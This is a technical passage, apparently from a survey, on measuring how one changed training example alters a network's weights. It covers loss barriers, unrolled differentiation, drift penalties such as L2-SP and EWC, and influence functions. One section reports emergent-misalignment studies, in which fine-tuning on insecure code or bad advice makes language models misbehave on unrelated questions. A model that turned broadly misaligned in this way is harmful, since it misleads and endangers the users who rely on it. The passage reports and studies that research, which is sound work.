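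Depth seems to make this divergence possible. In linear models, where the loss is convex, the nudged run stayed close to the original throughout training, as the recursion predicts when no curvature is negative and the learning rate is suitable. Adding one hidden layer made the variation in final loss more than ten thousand times larger. Networks trained on MNIST were less sensitive than the others. A one-bit change made them disagree on 0.30% of test images, compared with 0.56% when every source of randomness varied. On ImageNet, the figures were 20.6% and 20.7%.

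*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports that changing only the first batch of data has a similar effect to nudging one weight. This is closer to changing one example, although a batch contains many examples.

### The spawn-and-perturb experiments

Kwok and colleagues have mapped this sensitivity in the most detail, using a method they call spawn-and-perturb. They train a network for t steps, copy it, and add a small disturbance to one copy's weights. Both copies then train to the end with the same batches, the same augmentation and deterministic arithmetic. Without a disturbance, the copies finish identical. By varying t and the size of the disturbance, they can find out when training is fragile and how large a disturbance it takes to separate the networks.

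They used two kinds of disturbance. One is random noise spread over all directions. The other, a batch perturbation, is the gradient on a freshly drawn batch, rescaled to a chosen size. The disturbance from a changed example is also made of gradients, so a batch perturbation is the better stand-in for it. They expressed both sizes as a fraction of the network's scale at initialisation.

To judge whether the copies end up in the same low region of the loss, Kwok and colleagues use the loss barrier. For final weights θ and θ′ and training loss ℓ, it is

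barrier = max over α between 0 and 1 of [ ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − α·ℓ(θ) − (1 − α)·ℓ(θ′) ].

The first term is the loss of a blend of the two networks, and the other two terms make up the weighted average of their losses. The experiments use 11 evenly spaced values of α. In the earlier pair with swapped neurons, both networks output 3 at x = 1, and the network halfway between them outputs 0. If the correct answer is 3 and the loss is the squared error, the original networks each have a loss of 0 and the halfway network has a loss of 9, so the barrier is 9. If the loss is convex between two networks, the barrier is zero. A positive barrier therefore means that the networks lie in different convex basins.

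Most of their experiments used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Batch perturbations at initialisation led to large barriers even at 0.01% of the network's scale, the smallest size they tried when changing all the weights. They then applied changes at that scale to fewer and fewer weights. Even when only one weight differed, the two networks ended training with a barrier between them, although the change was well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware.

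This fragility fades quickly. The same disturbances led to much lower barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only disturbances of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier. Both kinds of disturbance separated the copies at initialisation, but later in training direction began to matter, and random noise separated them less than batch perturbations of the same size. Random noise may therefore understate the effect of a changed example late in training.

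Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not remove the barriers. In the transformers tested, the matching procedure found no reordering to make. The copies' hidden activations also became less alike as the barriers rose, which supports the view that the networks had learned different functions.

Training settings affected how fragile the networks were but did not eliminate the fragility. Wider, shallower networks were more stable, as were networks whose learning rate rose more slowly at the start. Combining the two improved stability further, but disturbances at initialisation still led to barriers. Networks trained with Adam were less stable than those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. Kwok and colleagues report in their main text that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, but in their appendix they report the opposite of both.

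Pretrained networks are generally much harder to disturb, but more pretraining does not always help. ResNet-50 classifiers transferred between CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100 had almost no barrier after small disturbances when fine-tuned from a late checkpoint. Results for language models were mixed. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a text model from 2018, on five language tasks, starting from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the tasks, matching questions to answers and judging whether one sentence follows from another, the longest-trained checkpoint had the largest barriers. OLMo-1B, a text generator with about a billion weights, also became less stable with more pretraining when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that heavily trained models may overfit their pretraining data and become brittle, but they did not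 test this explanation. In both models, earlier and larger disturbances still led to larger barriers.

### Slow growth and different minima

These findings are compatible with the slow, sub-linear growth that Hardt and colleagues measured, because a gap can grow sub-linearly and still be large. If the gap grew quickly during the first hundred updates and slowly afterwards, measurements taken every hundred updates would show sub-linear growth. Kwok and colleagues also found no exponential growth over training, even in pairs that ended with large barriers.

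The recursion eventually stops working. According to it, a disturbance a thousand times larger should leave a gap a thousand times larger. But in ResNet-50 classifiers fine-tuned from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, raising the disturbance from 0.001% to 1% of the initial scale increased the final distance only from 39.4 to 40.4. By then, the size of the gap depended on the training run and hardly at all on the initial disturbance.

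An example with one weight, w, shows how a tiny gap can lead to different minima. The loss, (w² − 1)²/4, has two lowest points, at w = 1 and w = −1, with a small hill between them at 0. The original starts at 0.001 and its twin, after a kick, at −0.001, both with a learning rate of 0.1. The curvature near 0 is −1, so the gap at first grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. The original ends at 1 and the twin at −1, a gap of 2. The growth is exponential only near the top of the hill, and the gap stays fixed once the networks settle in their separate valleys.

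The distance between two networks' weights also doesn't always predict the barrier between them. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 pairs were about 40 units apart with barriers of 0.00. Distance and barrier rose together in the ResNet-20 experiments, but distance barely predicted the barrier for BERT. Distance alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the networks in a twin study reached different minima.

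Algorithmic stability is compatible with this kind of divergence too. Its formal definition compares the average loss over many random training runs on one dataset with the same average on the other. Each pair of twins could end up in different minima while those averages stayed almost equal. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* gives some reason to expect this. Across 1,000 ImageNet runs, accuracy on the test images had a standard deviation of 0.118 percentage points, but the paper estimates that this would fall to 0.034 points with unlimited test data. The networks differ much more in which images they get wrong than in how many they get wrong.

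The effect of a changed example depends heavily on when it first appears in training. In Kwok and colleagues' standard run of 25,000 steps with batches of 128 images, the network is most fragile during the first 0.5% of training, or 125 steps. One epoch takes about 391 steps, so a replaced image would have roughly a one-in-three chance of appearing in that period. Its first effect on the weights could be very small. If the learning rate rises evenly to 0.1 over the first 500 steps, the first step multiplies the difference between the two images' gradients by only 0.0000016. But changing one weight is enough at that stage to send the two networks to different minima, so the replaced image would probably do the same, whatever it showed.

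An example that first appears later is more likely to leave the twins in the same basin, where its content may account for more of the difference. In a run that uses each example once, only one example in 200 appears in the first 0.5% of training. It is unknown whether this early period is as decisive when a large language model trains from scratch, because Kwok and colleagues disturbed language models only during fine-tuning.

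Summers and Dinneen, however, found no special sensitivity at the start of training. When they trained networks identically for 50 of 500 epochs before letting the randomness vary, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when it varied from the start. Two differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. Their randomness continued to vary until the end of training, whereas a spawned copy is perturbed only once. They also measured the spread in accuracy, and networks without a barrier between them can still classify individual images differently. A changed example falls between these designs, since it returns once per epoch but doesn't change the rest of the batch. If it first appears late, the two networks should therefore be less likely to reach different minima, but they may still disagree on individual inputs.

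### Calculating the effect without training the twin

The recursion needs only the weights, batches and learning rates from the original run, so a researcher can estimate the weight difference without training the second network. This method, called unrolled differentiation, treats the whole training run as one long formula and differentiates it.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, set it up by giving the chosen example a weight of 1 + ε in the loss. The original run has ε = 0, and ε = −1 removes the example while keeping its slot in the batch. Let u be the rate at which the network's weights change with ε. It starts at zero and follows

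uₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)·uₜ − (η/B)·∇ℓ(z),

where the last term appears only when the batch contains z. After the final step, −u is the estimated effect of removing z. This is the same recursion as before, with removal in place of replacement.

The Hessian of a large network is too large to store, but standard software can compute the product Hu directly, using about as much compute as a few gradient computations. Running the calculation forwards alongside training gives the full estimated weight difference for one example. This takes at least as much compute as training the twin, but comparing the estimate with a real twin shows when the small-gap approximation becomes inaccurate.

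Running the calculation backwards takes less computation when there are many examples to assess. It starts with one measurement of the trained network, such as its loss on a test image, and works back through the training steps to find how that measurement depends on the weights at each step. A single backward pass then estimates how changing each training example would affect the measurement. The pass needs a lot of memory because it uses the weights from every step, which take up about 100 gigabytes for a network with a million weights trained for 25,000 steps. Some earlier work went back through only the last epoch, which misses the effects of an example earlier in training.

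Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, avoids most of the storage. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each one. In their experiments it needed six saved checkpoints. With a single weight, constant curvature h and a dataset of N examples, the estimated effect of removing an example over K steps is

(∇ℓ(z)/N) · (1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ)/h.

As K grows, this approaches ∇ℓ(z)/(Nh), the formula that influence functions use for a network trained all the way to its minimum. In steep directions, the two soon agree. But in a flat direction with h = 0.001, η = 0.1 and K = 100, the last factor is about 10, while the influence-function formula has 1/h = 1,000. That formula would overstate the effect about a hundredfold, because 100 steps are far too few to reach the minimum in that direction.

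The segment method has its own drawback because it leaves out the growth in the gap that negative curvature causes. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes SOURCE as using the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian. For the usual losses, this matrix has no negative curvature, so at a suitable learning rate every gap in the calculation shrinks or stays the same.

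Even the full recursion with the true Hessian fails once the two networks separate for good. In the example with two lowest points, the recursion follows the original network's path to one of them. The calculated gap rises to about 0.8 and then shrinks almost to zero because the curvature at that point is positive, but the networks actually end 2 apart.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling. They retrained networks on 100 random subsets of the data, 5 to 100 times per subset, and checked how well each method ranked the subsets by their effect on a prediction. They also removed the examples that a method rated most influential for a test case, to see whether the retrained networks got that case wrong. SOURCE outperformed the existing methods on both tests, especially when training stopped before convergence or ran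 in several stages. But both tests change many examples at once and average over random training runs, which cancels much of the chaotic part of the difference. The tests are good evidence that SOURCE can predict the average effect of a group of examples, but much weaker evidence that it can predict the weight difference in one twin pair.

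## Fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint with a penalty on drift

Twin networks that start from random weights can head for different minima before the content of the changed example has much effect. To avoid part of this problem, a researcher can copy one trained network, with weights θ₀, and fine-tune the copies on datasets that differ in one example. Both losses include a drift penalty that grows as a copy moves away from θ₀, so a movement persists only if it lowers the rest of the loss by more than it raises the penalty. Pretrained networks are also harder to disturb than new ones, although longer pretraining does not always help.

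This design measures what the example does to one network during fine-tuning. If the example was already in the pretraining data, both copies have learned from it, and leaving it out of one fine-tuning set does not undo that. To estimate the effect of removal, the researcher has to subtract the example's loss from one copy's training objective, which trains that copy to reverse what it learned from the example.

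### Distance from the starting weights

The simplest penalty is L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommended it as the standard baseline for fine-tuning:

L(θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here L is the fine-tuning loss, ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the distance the weights have moved from the checkpoint, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary weight decay has the same form but penalizes distance from zero, so it can pull a network away from its checkpoint.

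Li and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on new collections of photographs. Average accuracy on 120 dog breeds was 85.1% with L2-SP and 81.4% with weight decay. When they restored the original output layer and tested the networks on ImageNet, the pretraining task, accuracy had dropped by 14.1 percentage points with weight decay but only 4.7 with L2-SP. Individual neurons also kept more of their original roles under L2-SP, which makes comparing twins' neurons by position more meaningful. These experiments replaced the whole training set rather than one example. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that L2-SP gave lower accuracy than weight decay on datasets that differed strongly from ImageNet.

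### How far the penalised weights move

Suppose that θ₀ is already at a minimum of the average loss, and that only one copy trains with an extra example. Along a direction with curvature h, moving by δ raises the average loss by about ½hδ². The extra example contributes gδ, where g is its gradient in that direction divided by the number of training examples. With the penalty, the total change in the loss is

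½hδ² + gδ + ½λδ².

At the lowest point the slope is zero, so hδ + g + λδ = 0, which gives

δ = −g/(h + λ).

The other copy has no reason to move, so this is also the weight difference between the twins.

If θ₀ is not at a minimum, both copies also move as they fit the rest of the data. Li and colleagues show that, near a minimum, each penalised solution lies a fraction h/(h + λ) of the way from the checkpoint to the unpenalised solution. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's cancels the movement they share. The remaining difference again has size g/(h + λ), as long as both copies have about the same curvature. If one example replaces another, g is the difference between their gradients.

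With g = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the sizes are:

| Curvature h | Movement without penalty | Movement with penalty | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00091 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0091 | 9% |

The penalty hardly affects steep directions and removes most of the movement in flat ones.

The penalty also changes how the gap grows during training, because it adds λ to the curvature at every step, making the growth factor per step 1 − η(h + λ). With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of −0.5, the gap grows 131-fold in 100 steps without a penalty. A penalty of λ = 0.1 reduces this to about 50-fold. With λ = 0.6, the total curvature is positive and the gap shrinks to about a third of its original size. A penalty can therefore keep twins in the same basin, but only if λ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative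 curvature along their paths.

### Is movement in flat directions noise?

Moving along a flat direction barely changes the average loss, but the movement is probably not just noise, because it can noticeably lower the loss on the example itself. With 1,000 training examples, g = 0.001 means that the example's own loss has a gradient of 1. The movement of 0.1 in the flattest direction of the table then lowers that loss by about 0.1, while the movement of 0.0001 in the steepest lowers it by only 0.0001. Almost everything the network has learned about this example comes from the flat direction, and the penalty removes about 91% of it. An unusual example is easiest to memorise in directions that matter little to the other examples, so comparing a penalised pair may not reveal the effect the researcher wants to find.

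If the twins use different batch orders, random steps also build up a gap between them, especially in flat directions. After long training at a small learning rate, the typical size of this gap in a direction with curvature h is proportional to 1/√(h + λ), where λ is the penalty strength. The example's effect is proportional to 1/(h + λ), so the penalty can shrink it more than the noise. When h = 0.01, adding λ = 0.1 divides the noise by about 3.3 and the effect by 11, which makes the effect harder to detect. In directions where the example has no gradient, the penalty reduces only the noise.

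Twins with the same batches have much less of this random noise, so a penalty helps them mainly by limiting growth along directions of negative curvature. It makes sense to train an unpenalised pair as well, and to treat movement that disappears under the penalty as a possible effect of the example until control pairs show that it is noise.

### Other ways to limit drift

Other methods restrict different kinds of movement. In this table, g is positive and "movement" means its size near a minimum.

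| Method | What it adds or changes | Movement | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | (λ/2)·Σ(θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ)² | g/(h + λ) | All weights equally |
| Elastic weight consolidation | (λ/2)·ΣFⱼ(θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ)² | g/(h + λF) | Weights that matter to the original task |
| Output divergence | λ times the average divergence between old and new outputs | About g/(h + λF) | Outputs on the chosen inputs |
| L1 | λ times the sum of the absolute movements | (g − λ)/h, or zero if g ≤ λ | The exact values of most weights |
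| Low-rank adapter | Trains W₀ + BA in place of W₀ | About g/h where the adapter can reach | Everything outside a few directions |
| Mixing in original data | λ times the loss on that data | g/(h + λh₀) | Performance on that data |

**Elastic weight consolidation** (EWC) multiplies each squared movement by the Fisher information Fⱼ, an estimate of how much weight j matters to the original task. Fⱼ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the network's outputs. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the penalty as an approximation of the loss on the old data by a quadratic with its minimum at θ₀. In *Forget About It* (2025), a separate gradient step on the penalty, with λ = 1, moves each weight a fraction ηFⱼ of the way back to its starting value.

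Unlike L2-SP, EWC shrinks movement by about the same proportion in flat and steep directions if the old and new data produce the same curvature. F is then about equal to h, and the movement is g/(h(1 + λ)), which is about 91% of the unpenalised movement when λ = 0.1. EWC is therefore better for preserving a network's existing abilities while letting it memorise something new. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it lost slightly less accuracy on the original task than L2-SP but was no better on the new one. Practical versions usually keep one F per weight and ignore how weights interact.

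**An output-divergence penalty** penalizes differences between the network's predictions before and after fine-tuning, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The weights can move freely as long as the outputs on the chosen inputs stay the same. For small movements, the divergence is approximately ½δᵀFδ, where F is now the full Fisher matrix, so the penalty resembles EWC with the interactions between weights included. For larger movements, this approximation fails, but the penalty still measures the actual change in outputs. In early experiments for *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that this penalty worked better than EWC for small, targeted changes to language models.

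**An L1 penalty** penalizes the absolute size of each weight's movement. A weight stays exactly where it was unless its gradient exceeds λ in magnitude. With a gradient of g = 0.001, setting λ = 0.0005 halves the movement in both flat and steep directions, and setting λ = 0.002 prevents it. Keeping weights exactly in place is difficult in practice because the slope of the penalty jumps at the starting point and the gradient from a single batch is noisy. Li and colleagues had to smooth the penalty, and training remained somewhat unstable. On one of their datasets, L1 gave worse results than ordinary weight decay. If the method does produce a sparse weight difference, the sparseness is partly due to the penalty, so it is weak evidence that the example's effect is naturally confined to a few weights.

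**A low-rank adapter** (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. The adapter limits the directions in which the weights can move, but not how far they move. Usually B starts at zero and A is random, so the first step can only use directions that A contains. Both twins must start with the same A, and repeating the experiment with other choices of A shows how much the result depends on it. The difference between two rank-1 adapters can have rank 2. Some unrestricted weight differences are also low-rank, but an experiment with adapters cannot test whether this one would have been.

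Hewitt and colleagues provide some evidence in favour of adapters. They trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, on one simple example of each desired behaviour, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". They then tested whether the models could show each behaviour in more complex text while their loss on general text stayed almost unchanged. LoRA did better than fine-tuning all the weights. Each run taught between 20 and 1,000 behaviours together, so each network learned from many examples rather than one.

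**Mixing in original data** puts the old task directly into the loss. It adds the old data's exact curvature, h₀, but requires access to that data throughout fine-tuning. If the original network generates the answers in the mixed-in data, the average loss on them equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so mixing becomes a noisy form of the output-divergence penalty. Both twins need the same added examples in the same positions. Mixing can also remove activation traces that the researcher may want to study.

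### Influence functions as a penalised comparison

The formula for δ also describes influence functions. Removing an example reverses the sign, and a matrix inverse performs the division in every direction at once:

θ without z ≈ θ₀ + (H + λI)⁻¹·∇ℓ(z)/N

With λ = 0, this is the classical influence function for N training examples. Practitioners add λ, called damping, because the inverse does not exist if the curvature in some direction is zero. Damping is equivalent to an L2-SP penalty centred on the trained weights, so a damped influence function estimates the result of penalised fine-tuning even if they add λ only to make the inverse exist.

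The constant fit to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 shows how accurate the formula is. With half the squared gap as the loss, the curvature is 1. The fitted value is 3, so the gradient of the loss on the number 5 is 3 − 5 = −2. Dividing by N = 5 gives a predicted shift of −0.4, but removing the 5 actually shifts the average by −0.5. The prediction is too small because removing the 5 also removes a fifth of the curvature. Dividing −0.4 by the remaining 0.8 gives the correct shift of −0.5. In a large dataset this error is usually much smaller.

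Damping can also correct for short training. In the earlier example with curvature 0.001 and 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the true factor was about 10, but the influence-function formula gave 1,000. Adding λ = 0.1 reduces the formula's factor to 1/0.101, or about 9.9. More generally, stopping after K steps at learning rate η acts roughly like a penalty of strength 1/(ηK).

*Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (Tanno, Pradier and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar result from continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks. To erase harmful training examples, Tanno and colleagues lower the network's probability of predicting them correctly while an EWC penalty keeps its weights near their old values. They show that a standard influence function takes a single step towards the solution of this penalised problem, and argue that solving the full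 problem should be more accurate. They also prefer it to retraining, which might produce a network unrelated to the one that needed repair.

### What influence functions approximate in deep networks

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tested the method by removing one training example at a time from a trained network's data. For each of 20 randomly chosen examples, they compared the influence-function estimate with the results of several ways of retraining. The networks included image classifiers, an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) and a small language model.

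The estimates matched retraining for logistic regression, a simple convex model, but not for deep networks. They did match a different quantity, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of weights that minimises

(1/N)·ΣD(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θ₀, xᵢ)) − ℓ(z)/N + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where f(θ, x) is the network's output on input x. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new output lies above a straight-line extrapolation from the old output. For squared error, it is proportional to the squared difference between the outputs. For the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, it is the KL divergence. The PBRF therefore combines an output-divergence penalty with L2-SP, while subtracting the loss on z pushes the network to forget that example.

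On a tenth of MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared the predicted changes in test loss with the results of three procedures. The table lists the correlations, where 1 is perfect linear agreement:

| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
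| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The individual correlations are uncertain because so few examples were removed, but the contrast between the PBRF and both kinds of retraining is clear. The agreement was weaker by rank than by size for some networks, such as LeNet, where the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52.

Bae and colleagues also found that most of the mismatch with retraining came from starting at the trained weights, adding the penalty and using a network that had not finished training. Errors from the linear approximation and from solving the equations inexactly were much smaller. When training continues on an unfinished network, much of the movement comes from further learning on the other examples rather than from the removal. A twin design can correct for this by fine-tuning a control copy for just as long and subtracting the movement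 the two copies share.

Researchers have since adopted the PBRF as a target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the same damped approximation to large language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses the PBRF as its reference for the effect of a group of examples. An estimate that agrees with the PBRF solves the penalised problem accurately, but it can still fail to predict an unpenalised twin, as it generally did in Bae and colleagues' deep networks.

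*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates influence without inverting the Hessian. The method samples weights using a random walk near θ₀ that favors low loss, and records the loss on each training example and on a test example. The influence of a training example is the negative covariance of its loss with the test loss across these samples. A penalty of the L2-SP form, with strength γ, keeps the weights near θ₀.

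The link to the earlier formula is easy to see with a single weight. If the summed loss has curvature H, the variance of the wandering weight is 1/(H + γ). If the two losses have gradients a and b, their covariance is ab/(H + γ), so the Bayesian influence is −ab/(H + γ), which is the damped influence function. For more complicated losses, the covariance also includes effects that a linear approximation leaves out.

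Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining on random subsets of the data. On CIFAR-10 it predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the inverse Hessian. Its predictions were worse for fine-tuning Pythia-14M, a small language model, which they attribute to difficulty sampling the weights. On the largest Pythia models they timed, it ran about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, but they did not retrain those models to check its accuracy. Like the tests of SOURCE, the retraining experiments changed many examples at once rather than one.

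### When the penalty changes what is learned

A penalty on drift can both shrink a change and favour one way of fitting the data over another. The clearest evidence for the second effect comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. These experiments change thousands of examples rather than one.

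Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues that used a KL penalty to suppress the broad misbehaviour, so that the model would misbehave only on the subject of its training data. According to this account, general misalignment is the easier solution to reach because it needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. Even a little further training without the penalty made the misalignment general again.

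If the general solution requires less movement, L2-SP might favour it, while an output-divergence penalty favours the narrow one. Two researchers could then fine-tune on the same data, both penalise drift, and reach opposite conclusions about how far the data's effect spreads. Changing the training schedule may not be enough to find the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned on broad questions at a similar or lower training loss.

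Kaczér and colleagues compared penalties on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, which they fine-tuned with adapters on 5,400 examples per subject. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, followed by the percentage on the training subject:

| Training subject | No penalty | KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 5% ordinary data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
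| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.6 / 51.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 4.4 / 52.0 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.4 / 17.2 |

The KL penalty suppressed most of the general misalignment but also much of the narrow behaviour that the data taught. One likely reason is that Kaczér and colleagues calculated the divergence on the fine-tuning data, so the penalty directly discouraged the model from learning that behaviour. Mixing in ordinary data kept the narrow behaviour almost intact, but models fine-tuned on the medical advice and security data answered general questions incoherently more often than they did with the KL penalty or no safeguard. A penalty on the squared distance between old and new activations had almost no effect at the strength they used. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences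 mean little.

Every model in the comparison used adapters, so the adapters alone did not keep the effect narrow. Kaczér and colleagues also cite earlier work that produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters in only a few layers.

The KL penalty also sometimes prevented harmless learning. On algebra simplification tasks with the operators' meanings swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at 0–1%. But on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, the penalty raised accuracy from 41.6% to 44.6%. A penalty that seems harmless on one task can therefore erase the effect of the data on another.

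Accidental features of the data can matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but that differences in response length largely explained the effect. In a twin study, the replacement example should match the original in such features unless the researcher wants to test them.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

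For L2-SP, λ has the same units as curvature, and the penalty halves movement in directions where the curvature h equals λ. A short pilot run without the penalty gives a useful starting point for choosing λ. If δ is the weight difference between the pilot twins, the curvature along δ is δᵀHδ/δᵀδ, which takes one Hessian–vector product to compute. A λ far below this value will have little effect on the overall difference between the twins, and a λ far above it will remove most of that difference.

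Training for K steps at learning rate η already acts like a penalty of about 1/(ηK), so a λ much smaller than that adds little. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, this value is 0.1. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable if η(h + λ) exceeds 2 in the direction of highest curvature, so a strong penalty may require a smaller learning rate.

Another way to choose λ is to decide how much the network may change overall. Hewitt and colleagues accepted only models whose loss on general text stayed below 1 + ε times the original loss, with ε set to 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001. If the original loss is 3, an ε of 0.0001 allows it to rise to 3.0003. They found large sweeps over training settings essential under such tight limits. This rule makes different penalties easier to compare, since the same λ has different effects with L2-SP and KL divergence. But the rule limits only the average loss,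 and a network can change considerably on rare inputs without raising that average much.

A sensible sweep begins with λ = 0 and then covers several powers of ten. Li and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1 and found that accuracy varied smoothly with λ. Both twins should use the same λ, and the researcher needs to repeat the control pairs at each value because the penalty also changes the noise. Choosing the λ with the largest apparent effect would bias the result, so the researcher should fix λ in advance or report the whole sweep.

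Sweeping λ helps show which directions an effect depends on, because an effect that depends mainly on flat directions halves at a small λ, while one that depends on steeper directions persists. In the example with 1,000 training examples, the movement in the flat direction (h = 0.01) lowers the changed example's loss by about 0.1 without a penalty, 0.05 at λ = 0.01, 0.009 at λ = 0.1 and 0.001 at λ = 1. When λ is much larger than every curvature, the weight difference is approximately −g/λ, a scaled-down version of the example's gradient. The researcher then learns little more from a penalised pair than from computing that gradient at the checkpoint.

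## Comparing the weights

The weight difference δ contains everything that distinguishes two finished twins, but it can be a list of billions of numbers. Summaries that take little compute, such as how far each layer moved, are a sensible starting point before looking at the direction and structure of the movement. All of these comparisons subtract one network's weights from the other's, position by position, so each position must have the same role in both networks.

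### When to match neurons first

If two networks start from different random weights, the researcher has to reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before subtracting their weights. Otherwise, the difference can be meaningless. For example, the two-neuron network from earlier and its swapped copy are √26 apart before matching and zero apart after.

Twins that share an initialisation usually don't need matching, especially if they start from the same pretrained checkpoint and stay close to it. Twins that start from the same random weights can drift much further apart, but Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that matching doesn't help them either. Running a matching procedure once is still a useful check. If it leaves the neurons in place, the researcher can subtract one twin's weights directly from the other's.

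### Distance in each layer

Let W be a layer's weight matrix in one twin, W′ the same layer's matrix in the other, and ΔW = W′ − W. The relative distance is

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖,

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing by ‖W‖ matters because layers differ in size. A layer of length 50 that moves by 0.5 has changed by 1%, while a layer of length 2 that moves by only 0.1 has changed by 5%.

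In large language models, a single training step changes most weights very little. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that most weights in Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, have sizes between 0.001 and 0.1, while most updates in one step are between 0.0000001 and 0.000001.

The next step is to compare each layer with the same layer in the control pairs. If the changed example moved a layer's weights by 2.0% and random replacements moved them by 1.9–2.1%, the distance is no evidence that this particular example mattered to that layer.

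Distance also treats every weight as equally important. The sum ½ΣFⱼδⱼ² roughly estimates how much the outputs changed by multiplying each weight's squared movement, δⱼ², by its Fisher information, Fⱼ, as elastic weight consolidation does. A movement of 0.1 in a weight with F = 0.001 contributes 0.000005, while a movement of 0.01 in a weight with F = 10 contributes 0.0005, a hundred times as much.

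### The share of weights that moved

Another simple measure is the share of weights that differ by more than the number format's rounding. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with coarse rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that bfloat16 loses any update smaller than roughly |w|/256, where w is the weight. For a weight of 0.01, this threshold is about 0.00004, or 13 times a typical update at the learning rate they used. Training programs often keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights in which small updates add up, so the 16-bit value may change only after many steps.

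Some studies count two weights as equal if they differ by less than a fixed amount, such as 0.00001. A weight that rises from 0.0001 to 0.000108 then counts as unchanged, although it has grown by 8%. Comparing the stored bits is safer. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) uses a relative tolerance of 0.001, which for bfloat16 weights gives the same answer as comparing bits.

The choice affected a debate about reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program scores a model's own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models using the fixed tolerance. RL left 68.5–96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning on example answers left 6–15% unchanged. The weights that RL changed were spread over almost all the layers.

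They concluded that weight changes were sparse mainly because the training text was close to what the model would already write. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own selected answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, whereas a preference-training method that usually changes few weights left only about 7% unchanged when the data were unfamiliar.

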